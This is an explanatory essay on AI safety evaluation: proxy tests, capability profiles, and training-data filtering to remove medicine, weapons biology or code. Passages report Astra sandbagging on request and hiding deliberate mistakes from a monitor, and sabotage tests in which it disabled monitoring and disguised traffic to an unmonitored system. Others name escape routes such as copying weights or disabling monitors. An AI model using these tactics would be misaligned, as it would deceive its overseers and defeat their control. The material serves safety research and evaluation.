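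A safety case is the full argument for a system's safety, with its evidence. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

### Proxy tasks and uneven systems

The weakest part of the argument is usually the proxy task. A failed test is reassuring only if a system that could do the dangerous task would almost certainly have passed. This is often a safe assumption about people, because those who can do a hard task can usually do easier related ones. Someone who can break into a well-protected browser can also write a simple sorting program. But an AI system might fail the easier task for reasons unrelated to the harder one.

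Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that a system has the dangerous ability at 20%, and expects a system without it to fail the proxy 90% of the time. If the proxy works as well as it does for people, a system with the ability would fail only 5% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the system has the ability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.72), or about 1.4%. If an uneven system with the ability would instead fail half the time, the chance after a failure is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.72), or about 12%, which is almost nine times as high.

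Astra's biology results show how much can depend on the choice of proxy. OpenAI thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill is a major obstacle for a novice trying to make a biological weapon, so it tests whether the model can solve laboratory problems. It bases the thresholds on experts' scores, in three cases on roughly the 80th percentile of the experts who took the test.

| Test | Threshold from experts | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
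|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The test with published procedures has a higher expert threshold than the one with unpublished procedures, but Astra did worse on it. Astra fell below the threshold on the first test and exceeded it on the second, so a developer who used only one would have reached a conclusion that depended on which test it chose. The comparison is rough because different experts set the two thresholds, 19 for one and 12 for the other, and Astra refused some questions. OpenAI treated Astra as High because it passed three of the four thresholds after the adjustment for refusals, although two of those tests may have become too easy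 to be informative.

The test of practical know-how has a different problem. It includes questions that only people who have tried a procedure are supposed to be able to answer, so a correct answer from a person suggests laboratory experience. Astra has no such experience, so it must have found the answer in its training data or worked it out.

The test may still predict danger, because the High threshold is about advising a novice. But good advice also requires some social understanding, because a beginner may describe the wrong symptom or leave out the step that went wrong, and the adviser has to work out what happened. Written test questions supply most of the relevant facts. Studies in which novices do real laboratory work with a model's help measure more of the skills an adviser needs, and OpenAI says that further such studies could change its conclusion.

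#### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A system can also pass a proxy test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component. But in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI suspects that such memories inflated the score, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

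The browser trial avoids much of the proxy problem because attacking real, well-protected software is very close to the dangerous task. This is possible in cybersecurity because experts can contain the attack and report the flaws to the software's maintainers. Developers can't responsibly run the equivalent test in biology, which would mean asking a model to create a new pathogen and seeing whether it spreads.

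OpenAI therefore still relies on proxies for the Critical threshold in biology. In one of its four current tests, the model predicts how well the surface proteins of three bat coronaviruses let a virus enter cells through receptors from 35 mammals. Astra's best score was 0.45, well below the test's threshold of 0.75. OpenAI chose this threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that setting one is difficult. The threshold is an informed guess about how well a dangerous system would score, and experience with human biologists may be a poor guide to that score.

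A system may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI's experimenters told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, an AI monitor that could read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol.

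The experimenters had asked for this behavior, so it isn't evidence that Astra underperforms on its own initiative. But the result does mean that OpenAI probably wouldn't reliably catch Astra if it did. If an assessor can't rule out deliberate failure, a low score is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. Deliberate failure can't explain a high score, which is one reason thresholds work better for confirming dangerous abilities than for ruling them out.

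### Abilities in combination

Separate thresholds for each ability can miss dangers that arise from a combination of abilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this. It warns that a system with strong hacking skills and the ability to carry out long plans by itself might break out of its restricted environment or disable the monitoring. OpenAI could then lose track of the system's other risks. A model rated High in cybersecurity therefore needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before large-scale use inside the company.

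OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines its tiers for loss of control by both the ability to work alone and the ability to deceive. At tier 2, a system has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex projects and can reliably evade detection. OpenAI adds that such a system "may still have relative strengths and weaknesses". At tier 3, the system surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading control.

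A very uneven system might not fit any of these tiers. If it surpassed every engineer but couldn't hide what it was doing, it would match tier 3 in one respect and tier 1 in the other. OpenAI describes these tiers, too, as exploratory.

The Astra system card's most direct tests of combined capabilities involve sabotage. OpenAI gave Astra an ordinary programming task and a secret second task, such as disabling a monitoring system, and told it to hide the second task from an AI monitor. To succeed, Astra needed technical skill and a convincing cover. It often fooled monitors that could read only its reasoning, especially when it had step-by-step instructions for the sabotage. It almost never fooled a specialized monitor that could also see its actions.

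In one of the exceptions, Astra redirected requests to an unmonitored system and presented the change as a permitted test, while also doing genuine work. The monitor was another AI system, so the result doesn't show how often a human reviewer would have accepted the explanation.

### Tracking the floor and the spikes

Morris and colleagues propose a broader way to watch for combinations of capabilities. They point out that current safety frameworks concentrate on spikes, such as skill in cyberattacks or help with weapons. They want developers to also track the capability floor as an early warning. This is their own opinion, not Google DeepMind's official policy.

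Take an invented system with the following z-scores.

| Release | Programming | Cyberattacks | Planning | Social understanding | Memory | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Second | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A report limited to cyberattacks would show no change between the two releases. But the second system can remember what it promised a contractor last week, so it may be able to complete a plan that the first would have lost track of. Its weakest ability has improved by two standard deviations, so the developer should test again how well it carries out long plans.

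The jaggedness index is less useful as a warning. With scores clipped at 3, it falls from about 1.9 to about 1.4 between the two releases, because the second profile is smoother. It would also fall if the system got worse at cyberattacks. A developer would therefore need to publish the scores themselves, or at least the floor and the main spikes.

Tracking the spikes over time would also show which abilities are improving fastest. Morris and colleagues give the example of a sudden improvement in finding software flaws, which could endanger power grids or banks before defenders catch up. Astra is a recent example of such an improvement. In an OpenAI test with 22 targets based on the kinds of software the company uses internally, Astra broke into 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into only one.

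The floor has weaknesses as a measure because it is the lowest of several scores. An error in one test can change it, and adding another ability to the list can lower it but never raise it. Morris and colleagues expect a higher floor to make dangerous spikes more likely, but they do not test this, and they call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks.

If an early AGI had human-level social understanding and far-superhuman ability elsewhere, social understanding might well be its weakest ability. A rise in social ability would then be the warning sign to look for, and developers could detect it only by measuring social ability at every release. OpenAI's policy of dealing with manipulation mainly after release gives it little reason to take those measurements.

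## Training experiments that remove a chosen subject

A developer can't tell from a low score alone why a system failed a test. An inability argument would be stronger if the developer had deliberately kept the relevant knowledge out of the system. Developers can attempt this with data filtering, which removes or masks chosen material before or during pretraining so that the model doesn't learn from it. If it works, they could choose some of the gaps in a capability profile instead of discovering them afterwards.

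### How developers filter training data

The developer collects examples of the unwanted subject, has experts or an existing AI model label them, and uses them to train a classifier, a program that scores how likely each piece of text is to belong to the subject. The developer then chooses a cut-off and removes everything that scores above it. To measure the effect, the developer trains one model on the remaining text and another on the unfiltered text, and compares their scores on the unwanted subject and on subjects the filter was not meant to remove. Both models need the same amount of training, because otherwise the filtered one might do worse just from having less text.

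The cut-off is a compromise. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents are about medicine.

| Invented cut-off | Medical documents removed | Medical documents left in | Harmless documents removed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 85 | 0.68 |
| High | 65 | 35 | 5 | 0.76 |

The F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's quality, is twice the number of documents correctly removed, divided by the number removed plus the number that should have been removed. The high cut-off scores better here, although it leaves seven times as many medical documents in the training data as the low one. A developer worried about a dangerous subject might reasonably prefer the low cut-off.

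### Removing medicine word by word

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the most detailed study of this kind, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from models trained on educational web pages. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute. The models were supposed to keep biology, a neighboring subject. Medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and viruses, but not psychology or public health.

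Earlier filters mostly removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford also filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. An article about an indoor farm might mention food poisoning in a single sentence. A document filter must keep that sentence or discard the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove a few words. Only about 23% of the web pages contained no medical tokens. The document filter flagged 18% of the pages, and about half the tokens on those pages weren't medical.

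Labeling tokens is difficult because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's internal activity into simpler features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They found 600 medical features in an existing Google model. They labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which needed little enough compute to run on all the training data. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages.

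The experiments tested two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. Masking leaves the medical words in the text, where the model can still use them as context for later words, but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal doesn't train the model to predict them either, and it replaces them with a placeholder so the model never sees them.

#### The compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss on medical articles, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, so lower is better. They then estimated how much compute (the total amount of calculation in training) an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is the ratio of the two:

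slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. A model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The slowdown increased with model size under both methods.

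Loss falls slowly as compute rises, roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a small number, so a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean that filtering made the model 7,000 times worse at medicine. If α were 0.05, that slowdown would correspond to a loss only 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss 19% higher.

The 7,000 figure also seems to be partly extrapolated. Under the usual training recipe, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the smallest model in the series used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. An unfiltered model that used 1/7,000 as much would be smaller than any in the series.

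Question-answering tests are easier to interpret. After filtering, the largest models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Token filtering also cut the rate of correct answers at least tenfold when the models answered common health questions in their own words, as graded by an AI judge. One model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes when asked how adults usually get botulism. Several models discussed the temperature in degrees when asked how to tell a cold from Covid.

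#### Damage to related subjects

Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. Rathi and Radford also varied the cut-off to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently harmed biology less than document filtering did. The harm was greatest in the subjects closest to the one removed, so a developer's definition of the unwanted subject also determines which useful abilities suffer.

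Filtering became about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered. Deliberately adding even a few errors to the classifier's labels also made filtering considerably less effective. In larger models, a lower cut-off could make up for a poor classifier, but it somewhat reduced performance in every subject.

A model trained without a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions, probably because a model can easily distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Smaller token-filtered models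 were much worse at telling one medical field from another, so a model trained this way may be unable to follow finer rules, such as answering questions about neurology but not about infectious disease.

### Biology related to weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on larger models and a more dangerous subject. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, from which they had tried to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their test questions covered related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself.

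The researchers began with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was identical in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

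Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. The first leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, without ever showing the options together.

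| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

*Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which led the project, describes the filtered models' biology scores as near random chance. That is true when the answers were scored separately, but when the models could see the options, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. They may have known some of the biology or just been good at eliminating implausible options.

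#### How long the gap lasted

Someone who downloads a model can train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by training their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of specialist papers from the same collection as the test questions. The filtered models improved but were still behind the original unfiltered model when the experiment ended. The experiment doesn't show how much more training would have closed the gap.

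Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model were much weaker than filtering. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful topics disrupt its internal activity. Its effect faded quickly under further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training the filtered models on the same articles restored none of their missing biology. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern in a model with 1.8 billion parameters, where undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing another suppression method.

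EleutherAI calls the result resistance rather than robustness because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. The 305 million tokens were about 1/1,800 of the original training text, and each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing cost would hardly deter a determined attacker. Obtaining the text could be harder, especially if it covered genuinely dangerous techniques that few people understand.

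#### Putting the information in the prompt

Filtering provided little protection when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but when given it, they could use the facts they lacked and did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. Agents may also be able to search for what was removed. The agents in AISI's July incident had internet access, so a similar gap in their knowledge might have lasted only until they found the right page.

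O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, hoping this would be even harder to undo than ignorance. They had an AI model rewrite the specialist papers with errors and added the results to the training data. The models' scores often went up instead of down. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarized the models with biological language and helped them guess, which is another reason to be cautious about the multiple-choice scores.

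### A third of a small margin

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their model's accuracy on four-option questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction. The percentage refers to the margin above the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

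(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost one third of the margin. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, these scores correspond to knowing about 12% of the answers before filtering and 8% after. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two fifths.

The unfiltered model knew very little about the subject, so the experiment provides little evidence of how filtering would affect a model with expert knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe the unfiltered model's size only as "medium". They found no significant loss in prose, programming, mathematics, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology at the cut-off they chose. Across other cut-offs, the mathematics results were noisier.

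The study also suggests that a classifier's test score may not predict how well it filters training data. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers, including simple word matching and a large language model with written instructions. The large model had the highest F1 score, 0.96, on documents that an AI system had written for the comparison. But when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the combined filter slightly increased the trained model's score on weapons questions. The smaller classifier worked better by itself. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. The only reliable way to evaluate a filter may be to train a model on the data it leaves.

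### One model with removable subjects

Filtering a subject out of the training data leaves the same gap in the model's knowledge for every user. A hospital laboratory may need a model that understands viruses, but training a separate model for each kind of user would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes training one model whose knowledge of particular subjects can be switched on and off. AE Studio, a software company, developed the method with Anthropic and calls it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

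GRAM adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for each restricted subject. They sit beside the main block of artificial neurons, called the core. The layer adds up the outputs of the core and any modules that are on:

output = core(input) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(input)

Here mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The training algorithm then adjusts the module every time, but the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Much of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module. During training on general text, the algorithm sometimes turns on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it. A developer can later remove virology by deleting its module.

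Roland and colleagues measure the effect with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means a model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training. The ratio is roughly the inverse of the compute slowdown, but it tracks progress within one training run rather than across a series of models of different sizes.

Roland and colleagues' first test used two million artificial children's stories on 48 topics, with modules for four of them. Stories on topics that the model kept had an average ratio of 0.95, almost the same as the 0.96 from separate filtered models. When they switched off one topic, stories about a deadline, the ratio for those stories fell to 0.61. A model that had never trained on those stories scored 0.65, which means it did as well on them as an ordinary model nearly two thirds of the way through training, presumably because stories about deadlines share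 most of their language and plots with other stories.

The second test used models of 800 million parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as filtering did. The loss of knowledge largely survived further training on about half a million tokens, a much milder attack than the 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*. One GRAM training run produced five versions of the model, whereas filtering needed five runs. In principle, the four modules can produce 16 versions.

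GRAM also worked better than ordinary filtering when only half the data had labels. Filtering let the unlabeled dangerous text through as if it were harmless. GRAM trained on the unlabeled text with all the modules on, and the relevant module still learned the most from it. The research is preliminary, and Roland and colleagues say Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. They also haven't worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions.

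If developers adopted this method, a model's capability profile would depend on which modules were on. A safety report would have to specify which modules were on during each test, and an argument that the model is safe because it lacks a capability would hold only as long as nobody could turn the disabled modules back on.

### Subjects without clear edges

These experiments all removed specialist knowledge, but filtering has been less successful against general tendencies. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for behavior that requires no precise knowledge. For example, a model can be rude using only words it learned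 from polite text.

None of these studies tried to remove social understanding, which seems closer to rudeness than to virology as a subject to filter out. If more than three quarters of educational web pages contain some medical words, an even larger share must reveal something about what people want or believe. A filter that removed all such text would take out novels, news, history and most conversation, and the model would probably be bad at language as well as at understanding people.

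Filtering is therefore more plausible as a way to keep a model from learning a technical specialty than as a way to build the kind of system without human models that Kumar and Garrabrant discussed. To build Hubinger's STEM AI, a developer would have to start with no data and add selected scientific material.

### Could a capable model rebuild what is missing?

The main objection to relying on filtering is that a model might infer the removed knowledge from what remains. For example, a model that has never read about locks might still work out how to open one from what it knows about springs and levers. The better a model reasons, the more it could recover. Removing everything that might help would also remove much of what makes the model useful.

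The most direct evidence comes from Marosi and Antal (2026), *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They withheld the training signal for individual skills in models of chess, the board game Othello, molecules, artificial bracket languages and web text. One chess model never received explicit training in how to respond to check, but ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that had. Models later trained on the withheld material needed only a small fraction of the data that an untrained model would need, and that fraction shrank as the models progressed. A 7-billion-parameter model regained a missing programming language in the same way. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering training data delays a capability.

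Chess is a favorable case for rebuilding removed knowledge because every response to check is an ordinary chess move, so a model that knows how the pieces move already has most of what it needs. Medicine contains more arbitrary facts. A particular drug's name can't be worked out from general chemistry, and the model that attributed botulism to social media shows how wrong a guess from the remaining text can be.

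In studies of larger models, Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, found that filtering works better with scale when filtered models are compared with unfiltered ones of the same size. This is compatible with Marosi and Antal's results because, as Roland and colleagues point out, larger models are still better at the missing subject in absolute terms. The following invented scores show how filtering can work better with scale even as larger filtered models score higher on the missing subject.

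| Invented model | Unfiltered score | Filtered score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Large | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions is six times as wide for the large model as for the small one, but the filtered large model still outscores the unfiltered small one. If the ability becomes dangerous at a score of 60, filtering keeps the large model below that score but may not do the same for the next model.

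A delay could still change the order in which abilities arrive. If the compute in the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years, a 30-fold slowdown in a subject would delay ability in that subject by about three years, and a 7,000-fold slowdown by nearly eight. These figures assume that nobody trains the model on the missing subject or lets it look up the answers, and that predicting medical text is a good measure of medical ability.

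Developers may be able to make relearning harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training steps that worsen a model's predictions of medical text. At one billion parameters, a model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to reach the unfiltered model's level as a model trained with filtering alone. This measures how quickly a model learns from new medical text, not whether it could work out the same things by reasoning.

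None of these models is a good test of reasoning. The largest has about 7 billion parameters, and the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* got fewer than half of the general knowledge questions right. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train it to follow instructions, let alone to work through long problems. A model this weak would probably fail to rebuild a missing science even if a system that can solve open problems in mathematics could do it easily.

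Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their trend could reverse in larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through the filter or from a search tool. They argue that filtering would still help, because a model that has to work out dangerous knowledge step by step leaves more written reasoning for a monitor to check. That depends on the monitor understanding the reasoning, but the one OpenAI tested on Astra missed most of the deliberate mistakes when Astra was told to hide them.

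An experiment could separate the two kinds of missing knowledge. Researchers would train models of several sizes on filtered text, teach them to reason in other subjects, and test them without search tools. Some questions would have answers that follow from the remaining science, and others would ask for arbitrary facts. If larger models improved only on the first kind of question, filtering would remain useful for withholding recipes, names and quantities, but not anything a good scientist could derive.

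## Training with and without code

In September 2025 a commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed leaving programming out of an AI system's training, so that an early AGI would be less able to escape from its developer. A superintelligent system could presumably teach itself to program, so the aim is only to gain time with systems that are dangerous but less capable. Programming is a much larger and more valuable subject than medicine or weapons biology, the subjects of the filtering experiments. It is also one of the abilities in which an early AGI would be far superhuman, according to the hypothesis.

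### What would fall behind

Most ways for an AI system to escape human control involve software, such as copying its weights to another machine, exploiting a flaw in the program that confines it, or disabling a monitor. A system that couldn't program would struggle to do any of these alone. It also couldn't automate much AI research, because researchers write programs to train and test every new model. Slower research may be the greater benefit, since people would have longer to study each generation of systems before the next arrived.

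A model trained without code could keep improving at language and social understanding, because novels, letters and news contain hardly any code. The effect on mathematics is less clear. Textbooks explain it in ordinary language, but a strict filter would also remove material written in Lean, a proof checker that is also a programming language. Engineering depends on code too, because engineers use simulations that somebody has to program. The resulting system might be better at negotiating than at science, roughly the reverse of Hubinger's STEM AI.

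### Small models with more or less code

To find out what else a model would lose without code in its training data, researchers run ablations, experiments that train similar models with and without one ingredient. The main ablations on code date from 2024 and used models that were small even then.

The largest set comes from the AI company Cohere. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters for *To Code, or Not To Code?*, first posted in August 2024. In one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each and varied only the share of code. The table shows the percentage change in score relative to the model trained without code, so a gain of 3.4% would raise a score of 50 to 51.7.

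| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Baseline | Baseline | Score of 0 |
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% | Above 0 |
| 75% | Gains roughly maintained | −31% | Higher |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% | 2.6 times the score at 25% |

Trained without code, the model solved no programming problems, so at this size omitting code has the intended effect. Its reasoning got a little worse, but its world knowledge improved slightly, since the model had more room for text that contained facts.

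The order of training also mattered. A model trained on code for 200 billion tokens, then on text with 10% code for another 200 billion, scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on text alone for the same total. Aryabumi and colleagues also tested the final stretch of pretraining, when developers concentrate on their best data. With 20% code in that data, reasoning improved by 3.6% and world knowledge by 10.1%. With no code, reasoning didn't improve and world knowledge rose by only 3.1%. A developer who removed all code would lose these gains as well.

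If the total amount of training data is fixed, adding code also removes ordinary text, which confounds the two effects. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) therefore ran two versions of the experiment in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* In the first, every model trained on 132 billion tokens in total, so any code replaced text. In the second, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of text plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. For each mixture, they trained five models of about 374 million parameters from different random starting points.

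Code helped most when the answer had a formal structure. In one task, the model had to turn a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formula stating who ate what. On the harder examples, the trend lines implied a gain of about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. Arithmetic improved too, although in the version with a fixed total it was best at 40% to 50% code.

Other abilities, including general knowledge and the recognition of implied meaning, got worse as the share of code rose. In one question from the implied-meaning test, someone asks "But aren't you afraid?" and is told that sharks never attack anybody. The model has to say whether the reply means yes or no. This test is the closest that either study comes to measuring social understanding, and code harmed performance on it even when the amount of ordinary text stayed the same.

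Petty and colleagues found that the effects of training on code varied across all the tasks they tested by more than chance would explain. Code strongly helped some tasks and hurt others. In the condition they analyze most fully, the average effect was not statistically significant. Omitting code could therefore make a small model's abilities more even, except for a large gap in programming.

#### Keeping track of boxes

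Code may also teach models to keep track of changes, a skill that social understanding needs. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by up to 12 changes, such as moving a map from Box 6 to Box 2. The models then had to state what each box contained. A programmer does something similar when following how the values in a program change.

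They compared ordinary models with versions trained further on code. The additional code clearly helped the DeepSeek model and Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, but helped Gemma and Llama 2 at 7 billion only slightly. Additional mathematics made little consistent difference, which suggests that not every kind of formal text teaches this skill. But the mathematics datasets were smaller than the code datasets, in one case several hundred times smaller, so the comparison is uneven.

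False-belief stories require the same kind of tracking, since a reader must remember where the object is now, where it was before, and who saw it move. A model that never trained on code might lose track of such a story. But the code-trained versions trained on 500 billion to 2 trillion extra tokens, and no comparison model trained on the same amount of extra prose. As Petty and colleagues point out, comparing such pairs of models can't separate the effect of code from that of more training.

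Training on code seems to harm the recognition of implied meaning but help with tracking events. None of these experiments gave the models a proper set of social tests, so it is unknown whether code helps or harms social understanding.

### Why rarer abilities come later

Removing code leaves fewer examples of some abilities in the training text, but it doesn't remove them all. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or a procedure for adding numbers. In their account, a model either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If so, removing code should delay these abilities.

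If learning a piece takes τ examples, and the piece helps to predict a fraction p of the training passages, the number of passages the model needs is about:

D = τ / p

An ability that is half as common therefore needs twice as much data. Michaud and colleagues showed this by training a small network on 500 artificial puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones added up to an even number. Some puzzles were much rarer than others, and the network learned them roughly in order from most to least common. It mastered each one fairly suddenly, although its average error across all the puzzles fell smoothly.

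Suppose a collection has a million passages, 100,000 of them code. Following a long chain of if-then instructions helps a model predict 1,000 of the passages, 900 of them code. Taking a hint helps it predict 500, none of them code. Suppose also that each ability takes a million examples to learn.

| Invented ability | Frequency with code | Passages needed | Frequency without code | Passages needed |
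|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following long if-then instructions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 9,000 | 9 billion |
| Taking a hint | 1 in 2,000 | 2 billion | 1 in 1,800 | 1.8 billion |

Without code in the training data, only roughly 1 in 10,000 passages involve following instructions, and the model needs about ten times as much data to learn to do it. It learns to take hints slightly sooner, because passages that involve hints make up a larger share of the remaining data. As a result, the model learns to take hints before it learns to follow instructions, whereas with code it learns them in the opposite order. This is the best theoretical reason to think that data filtering could change which abilities come first.

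Michaud and colleagues found that as large models grow, their predictions of a given word in real text usually improve in several steps. This suggests that predicting most words, unlike solving these puzzles, takes more than one piece of knowledge. An ability that depends on many pieces, some common in the training data and some rare, would decline gradually as code was removed.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that the inverse relation between frequency and learning time holds only for the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, in which a rare example changes the weights proportionally less. Developers often use other methods that rescale these changes, such as the AdamW algorithm in the Cohere experiments. The paper instead proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another, so a skill's position in the sequence determines when the network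 learns it.

The delay would then be shorter. In the puzzle experiment, frequency fell with rank k in proportion to k^(−1.4). If abilities follow that pattern, making one ten times rarer multiplies its rank by about 10^(1/1.4), or five, so the model would learn it after about five times as much training instead of ten.

#### A similar order in different models

Some skills also depend on others, however often they appear in the training data. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews evidence that broad training can give a network the prerequisites for learning a narrow skill. Ordinary text might supply some of the prerequisites for programming.

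Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested nine models on 91 simple tasks throughout pretraining. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires a model to form the new word and then capitalize it. The models usually learned a combined task after its parts. They also learned the tasks in a very similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, where 1 would mean an identical order.

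One of the nine models was trained on a mixture that favored code, and another on a mixture that favored ordinary language. Even so, the orders in which any two models acquired abilities had a correlation of at least 0.64. Such different mixtures should have produced clearly different orders if frequency in the training data alone determined them. This suggests that removing code might delay some abilities without reordering the rest very much.

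This evidence isn't decisive, because the tasks covered neither programming nor social understanding, and reducing the share of code is a much milder change than removing it. Liu and colleagues also found the consistent order only when they counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy, such as 80%. They didn't find it when they used a fraction of each model's own best score.

### From a slowdown to a number of years

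Rathi and Radford found a 7,000-fold compute slowdown when they removed medical words from training. If removing code had the same effect on programming, a simple formula would convert it into time:

delay in years = ln(slowdown) / ln(yearly growth in compute)

If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the delay is 8.85/1.61, or about 5.5 years. Because the calculation uses logarithms, the delay is less sensitive to the size of the slowdown than one might expect.

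| Slowdown | Compute grows 3-fold a year | 5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
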